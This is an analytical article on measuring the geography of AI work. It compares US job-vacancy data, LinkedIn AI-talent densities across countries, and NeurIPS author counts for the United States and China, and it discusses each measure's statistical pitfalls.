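A quotient of about 1 would mean that California was no more specialised in AI than the country as a whole. That is hard to believe of the state that is home to Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, and the Maryland team's densities for the same year give a quotient of 1.9 (1.07% in California divided by 0.56% nationally).

The national density of 1.62% is also too high to be consistent with the state densities. It has to be their average, weighted by each state's vacancies, and no realistic weights would produce 1.62%. Only seven states and the District of Columbia were above that figure, and most of them are small. The four most populous states were all below it: California at 1.60%, New York at 1.43%, Texas at 1.11% and Florida at 0.71%.

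The state figures imply an average of 1.17%. Dividing each state's AI vacancies by its density gives its total vacancies, and together the states had about 461,000 AI vacancies out of 39.3 million. With that average as the denominator, California's quotient is 1.60 / 1.17 = 1.4 and the District of Columbia's is 2.3. Vacancies that Lightcast couldn't assign to a state may account for some of the gap between 1.17% and 1.62%, but only if an unusually large proportion of them were AI jobs.

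The two sources still disagree about California, at 1.4 and 1.9. Lightcast's broader definition may be enough to explain this. Suppose a fraction *f* of the vacancies on the broad count are extra ones that the strict count would reject, and that employers post these in the same places as ordinary jobs. The extra vacancies then have a quotient of 1, and the broad count gives:

*LQ* (broad) = (1 − *f*) × *LQ* (strict) + *f* × 1

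The Maryland team's density of 0.56% is a little under half of 1.17%, so *f* is about 0.52. California's quotient on the broad count should then be 0.48 × 1.9 + 0.52 = 1.4, which matches the state figures. The match is partly luck, because the two datasets differ in other ways, but it supports the idea that a looser count makes AI jobs look more evenly spread.

### California's share after 2023

California's share of AI vacancies fell from over 25% in 2012 to 15.3% in 2023, then rose. The Maryland study ends in 2023, so it misses that rise. Stanford HAI gives two figures for 2025, 17.9% in its text and the 17.2% mentioned earlier, which matches the counts for individual states.

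| Year | California's share of US AI vacancies (%) | AI share of California's vacancies (%) | National average from the state figures (%) | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15.3 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 15.7 | 2.67 | 1.79 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 17.2 | 4.26 | 2.46 | 1.7 |

For 2024 the average from the state figures matches the published national density, so 2023 seems to be the exception. For 2025 California's quotient is 1.7 with either national figure. With the published national figures throughout, the quotient would rise from 1.0 in 2023 to 1.7 in 2025, but over half of that rise would come from the faulty comparison in 2023.

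AI vacancies also became slightly more concentrated across the country as a whole. The three largest states had 28.5% of them in 2023 and 31.9% in 2025. The Herfindahl index over the 50 states and the District of Columbia rose from 0.052 to 0.057, equivalent to vacancies being split evenly among about 18 states instead of about 19.

These comparisons draw on three editions of the AI Index, and Lightcast changed its methods between editions. The evidence for a reversal in 2024 is stronger because Kariuki found the reversal within a single edition. California, New York, Texas and Washington state all increased their shares that year after several years of decline.

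By contrast, the capital region's share fell. Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia together had 10.3% of AI vacancies in 2023, 8.5% in 2024 and 7.5% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Government hiring may explain the high 2023 figure. AI's share of vacancies in public administration rose by 89% that year, while it fell in nearly every other industry. In 2024, AI's share generally rose in other industries but not in public administration.

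So the Maryland team's end point came when large technology employers on the West Coast had cut their hiring and government demand was unusually strong. Some of the dispersal it found was probably temporary. The long decline in California's share is real enough, since even 17.9% is well below the level of 2012. But a study of 2018 to 2025 would likely have found a smaller shift than one that stopped in 2023. (The two sources don't even agree on what happened to demand in 2023: the Maryland team reported growth in AI vacancies, in a year when Lightcast found their share of the market down by a fifth.)

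### Papers, patents and companies

*The geography of AI* (Muro and Liu, 2021) combined job vacancies with six other measures of AI activity in a city, all per resident. Four of the seven measures concern research: federal grants to universities, federal contracts with private firms, papers at two leading conferences (NeurIPS and ICML), and patents. The other three concern business: companies selling AI products, vacancies that ask for AI skills, and online profiles that list those skills.

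They then sorted 384 metropolitan areas with a method called *k*-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, and an algorithm places each city in the group whose average profile is closest to its own. It recalculates the averages and repeats these steps until the groups settle. The result was five types of city:

| Type | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|
| Bay Area "superstar" (San Francisco and San Jose) | 2 |
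| Early adopters, above average on every indicator | 13 |
| Research and contracting centres, with substantial federal funding | 21 |
| Potential adoption centres, with some AI activity but below average | 87 |
| Others, with no significant activity | 261 |

The analyst chooses how many groups the method produces, so the borders between types partly depend on that choice. The underlying shares are more informative. The Bay Area had about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and companies. Muro and Liu put the combined share of the top 15 areas at about two-thirds of AI "assets and capabilities", but the web page summarising the study, Brookings' *The geography of AI*, gives it as over half. Even before generative AI arrived, jobs were somewhat more spread out than invention. The 87 potential adoption centres had about a quarter of patents and companies but more than 30%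 of AI jobs and workers.

Brookings repeated the exercise in *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), using 14 measures grouped under talent, innovation and adoption. The Bay Area had 13% of AI vacancies, the same as the rough estimate from the Maryland team's data. Site Selection's *AI the workforce how AI is changing the future of work* reports that the top 30 metropolitan areas had 67%. According to Dallas Innovates, that is a share of AI vacancies in the 387 metropolitan areas studied, so the share of all American AI vacancies would be slightly lower. The 30 most populous areas hold a little under half of Americans, so 67% is less extreme than it may sound.

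Comparing the two studies doesn't show that AI has spread, because they measure different things. In 2021, 15 areas had about two-thirds of the activity, which included papers, patents and companies as well as jobs. In 2025 it took 30 areas to reach two-thirds, but that figure covers vacancies only. The number of leading cities isn't good evidence of spread either. The 28 new "star hubs" had to score in the top quarter on talent, innovation and adoption, and there is always a top quarter, however concentrated the industry is. Brookings saw "only modest diffusion" beyond the main centres, though it thought generative AI was beginning to bring in more places.

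### How other technologies spread

Whether this is unusual depends on how new technologies normally spread. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, tracked 1,286 of them. They searched about three million American patents for two-word phrases that were absent from ordinary English before 1970 and appeared in heavily cited patents. They used Wikipedia to separate technologies, such as "cloud computing", from other new phrases, such as "performance metrics". They dated each technology's emergence to the start of its first sustained surge in patents. Its "pioneer locations" were the leading urban areas that together produced at least half of the patents mentioning it in the next ten years.

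The economists then looked for the same phrases in some 200 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, supplied by Burning Glass, as Lightcast was then called. About 51 million mentioned at least one of the technologies. To measure concentration, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the areas' shares divided by the average share. It is closely related to the Herfindahl index *H*. For *n* areas:

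*CV*² = *n* × *H* − 1

The coefficient is 0 when every area has the same share. Across 917 urban areas, it fell by 18.5% on average in the first decade after a technology emerged. At that pace, jobs would take more than 50 years to disperse fully.

Lower-skilled jobs that involved using a technology spread fastest. Jobs in research, development and production stayed in and around the pioneer locations, which kept a disproportionate share of high-skilled work for about four decades. The share of a technology's jobs that required a degree fell slowly, from 57% at first to about 50% after 30 years.

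By this standard, the Maryland and Brookings findings look like the same process at different stages. Kalyani and colleagues date the emergence of machine learning to 1994, so it was already 24 years old when the Maryland team's period began, and one would expect its jobs to be spreading. Generative AI was new to the job market in 2023, and one would expect its jobs to cluster. (It is too recent to be in the economists' own data.)

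California and Washington state's combined share of AI vacancies fell from 39% to 24% in five years. That is a very large change next to the typical fall of 18.5% in a decade, although the latter figure measures the coefficient of variation, not a share of vacancies. The hiring cuts at Amazon and Microsoft and the partial recovery since 2023 both suggest that ordinary diffusion explains only part of the decline.

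The split between using and developing a technology may matter most for interpreting the American figures. The Maryland team counts both people who create AI models and people who use them, so growth in the second group could lower California's share even if nearly all model development stayed there. Consistent with this, the share of AI vacancies in professional and technical services, which includes consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, rose from 13.5% in early 2018 to 24.0% in late 2024. Gupta, quoted by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, says companies in less digitised industries have been outsourcing their AI work to consultants. Consultancies have offices across the country, and much of their work is presumably applying AI for clients.

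Kalyani and colleagues warn that job advertisements eventually stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it, which would hide some of its spread. AI hasn't reached that point, since employers are naming it more often each year. The pioneer locations they list for machine learning, New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco, have remained centers of AI hiring. Thirty years after the technology emerged, San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco had the most AI vacancies per resident in the Maryland team's data. A year later, Axios' *Philadelphia region ranks among top 15 in US for AI jobs* (2025) reported that New York and Seattle topped the project's ranking of metropolitan areas.

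## Counting AI workers from LinkedIn profiles

LinkedIn profiles describe workers rather than the jobs that employers advertise. They also cover India, Israel and South Korea, which Lightcast's AI series leaves out. LinkedIn's *Future of Work Report* (2023) put its membership at more than 950 million. The company supplies figures on AI talent to Stanford HAI and the OECD.

In these figures, Israel had the highest density of AI talent in 2023, followed by Singapore and South Korea, and India had the fastest growth since 2016. Israel and Singapore have kept the top two places even though the definition of AI talent later changed. The growth rates are much less reliable because they depend heavily on which members LinkedIn counts as AI talent.

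### From profile to density

LinkedIn members write their own job titles and list their own skills. According to the OECD's note *LinkedIn data*, LinkedIn sorts the titles into about 15,000 occupations and then into about 3,600 broader jobs that ignore seniority, so junior and senior data scientists are in the same group. It also lists more than 41,000 standard skills, some of which its staff classify as AI skills. In 2023 it divided the AI skills into "AI engineering", such as machine learning and computer vision, and "AI literacy", such as using ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.

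To find the AI jobs, LinkedIn works out which 50 skills are most characteristic of each occupation. It scores skills with a formula called TF-IDF, which favours those that are common in the occupation and rare elsewhere:

Score = frequency of the skill in the occupation × log(number of occupations / number of occupations where the skill appears)

Microsoft Word appears in nearly every occupation, so its logarithm is close to zero and it gets almost no weight. LinkedIn treats an occupation as an AI job if AI skills are prevalent in it. Machine learning engineers and all data scientists qualify, although nearly half of the vacancies for data scientists failed Rathinam and Kinoshita's stricter test.

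Dividing the members who count as AI talent by all members in the country gives its density. The rule for who counts has varied from one publication to the next:

| Publication | Who counts as AI talent |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, August 2023 | Anyone in an AI job or with at least one of 121 AI skills |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Anyone in an AI job or with AI skills on their profile |
| OECD note on the 2023 data | Anyone in an AI job |
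| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Anyone who has ever held an AI job or lists at least two AI skills |

Stanford HAI's 2024 edition and the OECD's note describe data for the same year, but a statistics professor who lists machine learning as a skill would count only under Stanford HAI's rule. *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, an article on the OECD's website, defends the narrower rule as a better way to identify truly skilled people, but acknowledges that it can miss researchers and policymakers who work extensively on AI. The OECD's note is inconsistent because it defines AI talent as people in AI jobs, then describes it as a broader measure than AI skills that also includes people with AI job titles.

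The published densities are low enough to suggest that LinkedIn used the narrower rule, or something close to it, for the 2023 figures. In its August 2023 report, LinkedIn counted anyone with a single AI skill and found that AI talent made up 1.7% of members in the median country in 2022. The highest density in Stanford HAI's 2024 edition, for 2023, was 1.13%. Part of the gap comes from LinkedIn's removal of "data structures" and the data-handling software pandas, which many ordinary programmers use, from its list of AI skills. But LinkedIn had also added dozens of newer skills, and the removals alone seem unlikely to have pushed every country below the earlier median.

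A skills-based count can be many times larger than one based on job titles. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) estimates that companies could enlarge their pool of AI candidates 8.2 times by looking at skills instead of degrees or job titles. The larger pool is made up of people who might be able to do AI work, so it is closer to Gehlhaus and Mutis's broad definition than to a count of people who do it now.

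### Density in 2016 and 2023

Stanford HAI's 2024 edition gives each country's density in 2023 and its percentage growth since 2016. The 2016 level follows from these:

Density in 2016 = density in 2023 / (1 + growth)

For India this is 0.42% / 3.63 = 0.12%, and for Israel it is 1.13% / 2.16 = 0.52%. The table gives the result for all 15 countries in the chart.

| Country | 2016, implied (%) | 2023 (%) | Growth (%) | Percentage points added |
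|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 0.52 | 1.13 | 116 | 0.61 |
| Singapore | 0.32 | 0.88 | 172 | 0.56 |
| South Korea | 0.53 | 0.79 | 50 | 0.26 |
| Luxembourg | 0.36 | 0.74 | 107 | 0.38 |
| Finland | 0.42 | 0.71 | 70 | 0.29 |
| Germany | 0.26 | 0.69 | 169 | 0.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.28 | 0.68 | 142 | 0.40 |
| Netherlands | 0.35 | 0.61 | 75 | 0.26 |
| Sweden | 0.37 | 0.56 | 51 | 0.19 |
| Ireland | 0.21 | 0.55 | 161 | 0.34 |
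| France | 0.35 | 0.49 | 41 | 0.14 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.45 | 188 | 0.29 |
| Denmark | 0.13 | 0.42 | 213 | 0.29 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.42 | 263 | 0.30 |
| Cyprus | 0.12 | 0.40 | 229 | 0.28 |

India's density grew fastest in proportional terms, but Israel's rose by twice as many percentage points. Israel's density was 4.5 times India's in 2016 and 2.7 times in 2023, while the difference between them widened from 0.41 to 0.71 percentage points, as with places D and A in the hypothetical example at the start.

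South Korea was level with Israel in 2016, to within rounding, but had fallen behind both Israel and Singapore by 2023. France had the slowest growth and fell from about seventh to eleventh among the 15.

The countries that started with the lowest density mostly grew fastest, but part of this apparent convergence comes from how Stanford HAI chose the countries. The growth chart, like the density chart, covers the 15 countries with the highest density in 2023. A country that started at 0.12% had to more than triple its density to be included, while South Korea would have qualified with no growth at all. Countries that started low and grew slowly are missing, and including them would weaken the pattern.

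A country's share of the world's AI talent also depends on how many LinkedIn members it has. If India's membership grew faster than Israel's, as seems likely, India's share of the two countries' combined AI talent rose more than the densities suggest.

### Why the United States is outside the top 15

The United States doesn't appear in the table because its density in 2023 was below Cyprus's 0.40%. Stanford HAI put the density at 0.48% among American men and 0.21% among American women, which gives about 0.35% overall if LinkedIn has similar numbers of American men and women. Israel's density was about three times as high.

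But the United States has more than 30 times Israel's population. If people in the two countries were equally likely to use LinkedIn, the United States would have about ten times as many AI workers as Israel. So its low density is consistent with its large lead in Zeki's count of authors and inventors.

Ranking countries by density favors small ones, because one strong technology cluster can dominate the national average. Singapore is a single city, while the American figure averages San Jose with thousands of places that have hardly any AI jobs. LinkedIn's American membership is also broad, and the denominator includes all of it. LinkedIn's report lists nurses, drivers, cashiers and childcare providers among the common occupations of its American members.

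### Did AI talent in Singapore grow threefold or twentyfold?

LinkedIn's August 2023 report also includes an AI Skills Index, which compares the share of members with at least two AI skills in June 2023 with the share in January 2016. Singapore's share rose twentyfold, the most of 25 countries, whereas a 172% rise in density means growth to only 2.7 times its starting level. The table compares the two measures for the five countries where the index grew fastest.

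| Country | Rise in share with two or more AI skills | Rise in AI talent density |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| Finland | 16 times | 1.7 times |
| Ireland | 15 times | 2.6 times |
| India | 14 times | 3.6 times |
| Canada | 13 times | 2.9 times |

The order of the five countries also differs between the measures. India and Canada had the smallest rises in the index but the largest in density. Finland had the second-largest rise in the index and the smallest in density.

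The two-skill threshold probably explains some of the difference. Suppose members list AI skills at random and independently, with an average of λ AI skills per member. When λ is small:

Share with at least one AI skill ≈ λ

Share with at least two AI skills ≈ λ² / 2

If λ rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the share of members with one skill triples, but the share with two rises ninefold. People who list machine learning often list deep learning too, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. The figures in LinkedIn's report fit this pattern. Its median share of AI talent, which requires only one skill or an AI job, rose less than sixfold, from 3 per 1,000 members in 2016 to 17 per 1,000 in 2022. The share with two skills rose ninefold across the 25 countries by mid-2023, although the later end date explains part of the difference.

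The list of skills also tends to inflate growth in the index. It included prompt engineering, text-to-image generation and generative pre-training, which hardly anyone could have put on a profile in January 2016. And a machine learning engineer who already had the job in 2016 but added the relevant skills in 2020 would raise the index without raising the number of people in AI jobs.

The 2.7 times figure is probably the better guide to how many more people build AI systems in Singapore. The twentyfold figure mostly reflects how much more often Singaporeans mention AI skills. Neither figure counts people, though press coverage has treated the index as a headcount. Inc42's *India Among The Top Five Countries With Fastest Growing AI Talent* (2023) reported that India had "14 times more people" who had added AI skills. The index measures a share of members, so if India's membership had doubled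 over the period, the number of people would have risen 28-fold. LinkedIn made the same mistake when it wrote that the "number" of AI-skilled members was nine times larger worldwide.

### Skill penetration

LinkedIn has a third measure, relative skill penetration, which puts India and the United States ahead of Israel and Singapore. It starts from the 50 most characteristic skills of each occupation. If four of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, the penetration among engineers is 4/50, or 8%. LinkedIn calculates this for each occupation in a country and compares the result with the global average for the same occupations:

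Relative penetration = average penetration over the country's occupations / global average over the same occupations

Stanford HAI reported that from 2015 to 2023, occupations in India had on average 2.8 times as many AI skills among their top 50 skills as the same occupations had globally. The ratio was 2.2 for the United States, 1.9 for Germany, 1.6 for Israel and 1.5 for Singapore.

Countries rank differently by penetration than by density because penetration adjusts for differences in their mix of occupations. Suppose software engineers make up 10% of members in one country and 2% in another. Two of the engineers' top 50 skills are AI skills in the first country, and four are in the second. The second country has twice the penetration, but the first could easily have more AI talent per member because its proportion of engineers is five times as high.

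Green and Lamby's method did the reverse, letting only the mix of occupations vary. A country's density depends on both the mix of occupations and the use of AI within them, so neither method is a substitute for measuring density itself. Israel's position suggests that its lead comes largely from having many people in technical jobs, while Indian and American members seem more likely to list AI skills in a given job.

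Penetration is also a poor measure of how many people have AI skills. It counts every AI skill in the top 50 equally and ignores any ranked lower. LinkedIn includes only occupations that exist in both the country and the global benchmark, so if a country has only two occupations that use AI skills, its score depends on those two.

The scores have changed too sharply between editions to be a good guide to trends. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index report* (2025) gave Israel a score of 0.87 for 2015 to 2024, about half its previous score and below the global average, although the same report found that Israel had the highest density of AI talent of any country. The United States rose to 2.6 and overtook India, at 2.5. Both editions use skills that members added from 2015 onwards, so one more year of data would not normally halve a country's score. A change in the skills list or the benchmark is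 a more likely cause.

### What people put on their profiles

LinkedIn relies on what members write about themselves, and they have good reasons to mention AI when employers are looking for it. By LinkedIn's count, the number of members with AI skills grew by 7.7% in the six months before ChatGPT appeared and by 13% in the seven months after. Some of these people had learned new skills, but others had presumably relabelled work they already did as AI, or updated their profile after trying a chatbot.

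Separating AI engineering from AI literacy should keep most chatbot users out of the count, but the boundary has become less strict. By the 2025 edition, the engineering list included "AI productivity", "AI strategy" and "custom GPTs" (versions of ChatGPT that users can set up without programming). A marketing manager who listed "AI productivity" and "AI strategy" would count as AI talent. LinkedIn describes the two groups as mutually exclusive, yet "generative AI" is on both lists.

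Job titles also change with fashion. The number of American members with a "Head of AI" role nearly tripled in the five years to 2023. Some companies had created new positions, but others may have renamed an existing head of data science. A software engineer can likewise become an "AI engineer" while doing the same job. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, 26.9% of moves into AI engineering in the United States came from software engineering. The titles don't show how many of these moves involved different work.

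The current rule also makes it hard for the count to fall. Someone who worked as a data scientist for a year and then became a teacher still counts as AI talent, because the rule includes anyone who has ever held an AI job. Few people delete old skills from their profiles. During a slump in AI hiring, density could therefore keep rising while the number of people doing AI work fell.

### Who has a profile

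Even if every profile were accurate, LinkedIn's members would not represent the whole workforce. The measured density depends on how likely AI workers are to join compared with everyone else:

Measured density = true density × (share of AI workers on LinkedIn / share of all workers on LinkedIn)

Suppose AI workers are 0.3% of a country's workforce, and 80% of them are on LinkedIn but only 20% of all workers are. The measured density is 0.3% × 80/20 = 1.2%, four times the true figure. If nurses and builders then join LinkedIn, so that 40% of all workers are on it, the measured density drops to 0.6% even though the true figure hasn't changed. Measured growth rates therefore partly reflect who has joined LinkedIn since 2016, and the bias can go either way.

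To limit the problem, LinkedIn normally includes only countries where its members make up at least 40% of the labour force and where it records at least ten AI hires a month. *LinkedIn data* explains that India falls short of the 40% threshold but is included because of its economic importance. Stanford HAI warned in its 2024 edition that South Korea was also below the threshold.

India's density was 1.01% in 2025, the same as Canada's, but this is clearly not a share of its workforce. If it were, India, with more than 500 million workers, would have over five million AI workers, about a hundred times the number of authors and inventors that Zeki found there. LinkedIn's Indian members are disproportionately professionals, because a large share of Indian workers are farmers or labourers who have no use for the site.

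The same selection may also explain why India's figures for men and women are so close. In most countries, the density of AI talent in 2024 was much higher among men than among women, often about twice as high, but in India it was 0.89% among men and 0.92% among women. Indian women on LinkedIn may be an even more select group than Indian men on the site. India's rapid growth may well be real, since it appears in every edition, but its density of AI talent is not comparable with that of countries where most workers have a profile.

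The same bias probably raises South Korea's measured density. If Koreans who use LinkedIn tend to work in technology or for international firms, the country's third place in 2023 was too high. LinkedIn seems to have been cautious about South Korea too, as its own report that year covered 25 countries and left South Korea out.

LinkedIn's sample also lacks Japan and mainland China, so the "global" average used for skill penetration leaves them out. A claim that Israel leads the world in AI talent density therefore means that it leads the countries in the sample, which are mostly those where LinkedIn is widely used.

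### The series since 2023

Stanford HAI has published LinkedIn densities for two more years. The table puts the three editions side by side.

| Country | 2023 (2024 edition) | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1.13 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| Singapore | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Luxembourg | 0.74 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Ireland | 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Germany | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
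| South Korea | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Canada | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| India | 0.42 | about 0.9 | 1.01 |
| United States | under 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Israel's density appears to have risen by 75% in 2024 and by 6% in 2025. Most of the first jump comes from the new definition. Canada's figures show how much difference it made. The 2025 edition gives a density of 0.93% in 2024 and growth of 166% since 2016, which implies 0.35% in 2016. The 2024 edition implies 0.16% for 2016, so revisions to the method more than doubled the estimate for that year.

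Combining figures from different editions greatly overstates growth. Canada's density would appear to have risen more than sixfold, from 0.16% in 2016 to 1.01% in 2025, but it rose about threefold from the revised 2016 figure of 0.35%. The break between editions is also visible in India's growth since 2016, which was 263% in the edition ending in 2023 and 252% in the one ending in 2024, although its density was still rising.

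Women's share of AI talent also changed, from 26.7% in the OECD's data for 2023 to 30.5% in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition. That edition described the share as remarkably stable over time, so the change in method probably caused this increase too.

The ranking of countries has changed less between editions than the levels have. Israel and Singapore came first and second in all three editions. India still had the fastest growth since 2016 in the 2025 edition, which compared it with a wider group of countries. Costa Rica (240%) and Portugal (237%) were close behind, and neither had been in the earlier growth chart. The new definition lowered South Korea's rank the most, from third to about tenth in a single year.

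The 2026 edition measures growth in density from 2019 instead of 2016. The United Arab Emirates had the fastest growth to 2025, at 121%, followed by India at 120% and Saudi Arabia at 113%. The chart shows only the 15 fastest-growing countries, and its lowest figure is 75%. Stanford HAI wrote that density grew by at least 75% in every country in the sample, but growth outside those 15 was presumably slower.

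More recent LinkedIn figures measure other things, such as hiring. LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* reports that AI engineering hiring in India grew by 59.5% in a year, according to LinkedIn's update for April 2026. An engineer who moves between two Indian companies counts as a hire but doesn't add to the country's AI talent.

The property firm CBRE counted 751,000 AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 45% in a year. According to The State of AI, a website that examined the figure, it rests on LinkedIn members' own descriptions of their jobs and skills. Rathinam and Kinoshita's estimate of 519,000 for the United States alone, three months earlier, is roughly in line with CBRE's count. But the 45% rise is hard to trust, because the American density had risen by only 13% in the year to 2025. Some of the workers added to the count probably held the same jobs a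 year earlier and had since changed their profiles.

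## Counting researchers from conference papers

Mainland China is missing from both LinkedIn's figures and Lightcast's AI series. Conference papers fill that gap, because each one lists its authors and the institutions they work for, in any country. A publication record is also harder to inflate than an online profile, since reviewers have to accept a paper before its authors are counted. But papers cover far fewer people, because most AI workers never publish.

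Most of these counts use papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS), one of the field's most selective annual meetings. In 2016 its papers listed about ten authors working in the United States for every one in China, but by 2025 they listed more in China. The number of US-based author listings grew almost ninefold over those years, even though the US share fell.

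To count researchers from conference papers, an analyst chooses one or more conferences and lists all the authors or draws a sample. The affiliation printed on the paper gives each author's workplace. The analyst also decides whether to count every author on a paper or only the first.

### The first counts

Element AI (2019), a software company in Montreal, surveyed the authors at 21 AI conferences held in 2018, up from three conferences in its previous report. It found 22,400 authors, 19% more than in 2017 and 36% more than in 2015. Analytics India Magazine listed the leading countries: 10,295 authors in the United States, 2,525 in China, 1,457 in the United Kingdom, 935 in Germany and 815 in Canada. That gives the United States 46% of the total and China 11%. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the five countries together had more than 70%.

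Element AI also searched online for people who described themselves as AI specialists and found 36,524, most of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Germany. China, which ranked second by number of conference authors, wasn't in the top five by self-description. The most likely reason is that LinkedIn is mainly a Western platform, an explanation that BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* gave for the company's first report. BetaKit added that the conferences in that report were nearly all English-language events in the West, so the author count may have missed some Chinese researchers too.

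*Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied two groups of authors from a single conference, NeurIPS 2018. The "elite" group was the 113 authors whose papers the organisers had chosen for oral presentation. Ten of them were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to. The "upper-tier" group had 3,824 authors. MacroPolo picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of them at random and looked up their careers. From this sample it estimated that about 955 upper-tier authors were Chinese-born, and that 59% of these worked at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones.

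MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points for this sample. That is about right for the share of the 1,087 who were Chinese-born, but the split between workplaces is based on only about 60 people, so the margin for the 59% figure is about 12 points. MacroPolo also dropped some authors at Chinese institutions because it couldn't find where they had studied, which would make the Chinese share too low. The pilot determined workplaces only for Chinese-born researchers, so it can't be used to estimate how many researchers of all origins worked in each country.

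Another early study, MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), was also imprecise. It sampled from ten years of NeurIPS authors, 15,616 in all, and estimated that 1,712 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees were working in the United States. Its margin of error was 23%, so the true number could have been between about 1,300 and 2,100.

### Which country gets the credit?

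Suppose a paper has four authors. The first works in Boston and the other three at one university in Beijing. Four common counting rules credit the two countries differently:

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Count every author | 1 | 3 |
| Count the first author only | 1 | 0 |
| Credit each country once per paper | 1 | 1 |
| Split the paper equally among its institutions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

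*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) uses the last rule for papers at three machine learning conferences, giving each of a paper's *k* different affiliations a weight of 1/*k*. If the three Beijing authors worked at three different institutions, China would get 0.75 of the paper instead of 0.5, although the same people wrote it.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student, so counting first authors shows where people lead projects and, to some extent, where they train. Counting every author also includes supervisors and collaborators, but gives more weight to countries where papers have long author lists.

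The choice between counting all authors and counting only first authors can matter a good deal. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted research on bias in AI systems both ways. The United States had 1,145 authors and China 241, a ratio of 4.8 to 1. Among first authors, the numbers were 304 and 49, or 6.2 to 1. China ranked second by number of authors, but the United Kingdom, with 183 authors, ranked second by number of papers (79 to China's 60).

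Affiliations also need interpreting, because an institution may employ researchers outside its home country. In its pilot, MacroPolo assigned people to the country where their institution has its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's large research laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. This method is sensible for measuring which country's companies employ the talent, but not for measuring where people live. MacroPolo's next study used headquarters in one chart and the researcher's physical location in another.

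MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) counted current graduate students among the researchers working in the United States. It calculated that if all international students left, the country would lose more than 60% of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20% of its top-tier researchers overall. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that students made up a little under a third of the American total.

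### The American share from 2019 to 2022

The Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020) introduced the Global AI Talent Tracker, a study by Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee. The study sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. American institutions employed nearly 60% of them, Chinese institutions 10.6%, and European institutions 10.2%.

MacroPolo repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022 and found that the share working at American institutions had fallen from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28% (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025).

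Since these are samples, some of the change could be chance. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* independent authors, the 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 675) = 0.037

So the American share in 2019 was probably between about 55% and 63%. But co-authors often share a workplace, and if a sample takes in whole papers, its authors aren't independent. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by a factor that depends on the number of authors per paper, *m*, and the correlation between co-authors' workplaces, *ρ*:

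Factor = √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With four authors per paper and a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the factor is √2.5 = 1.6 and the margin grows to about 6 points. (If the sample draws authors one by one from the full list, the smaller margin is right for that year's conference. The larger one is still safer for drawing conclusions about the wider pool of researchers behind it.)

A fall of 17 points is well outside either survey's margin of error. Even if both margins were 6 points, the margin for the difference between the surveys would be about 8. The rise in China's share is just as unlikely to be due to sampling error.

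Changes for smaller countries are harder to distinguish from sampling noise. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which presents the 2022 results, MacroPolo says that the United Kingdom, South Korea and continental Europe "slightly raised their game" as places to work. For a country with 5% of 675 authors, the margin of error is between 1.6 and 2.6 points, so a slight rise could easily be noise. MacroPolo warns in *Regional Dives* that its sample for the whole Middle East has fewer than 35 people, so one person taking a job in a different country would change a country's share of the region by about 3 points.

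The conference also grew. It accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. Applying the shares of authors to the number of papers gives a rough idea of what happened to each country's output:

| | 2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | up 87% |
| United States | 59% × 1,428 = 843 | 42% × 2,671 = 1,122 | up 33% |
| China | 11% × 1,428 = 157 | 28% × 2,671 = 748 | 4.8 times |

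American institutions thus produced about a third more papers in 2022 than in 2019, although their share fell from 59% to 42%. They accounted for 22% of the conference's growth and Chinese institutions for 48%. The fall in share doesn't show that researchers left the United States, because it occurred as the conference grew faster than American output. The table also doesn't show how many people were involved, since the same researchers may have published more papers each.

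The American lead was larger among what MacroPolo calls the top 2% of researchers. MacroPolo found that the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for them in 2022. The United States also had 60% of the top 25 institutions.

### China passes the United States

Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, has figures for 2016. It seems to count every author on every paper, so a person with three papers is counted three times. Its *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview* lists 1,019 author entries for the United States, 166 for the United Kingdom and 104 for China. By 2019, China had moved into second place, with 728 entries to the United States' 2,992 in the site's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview*.

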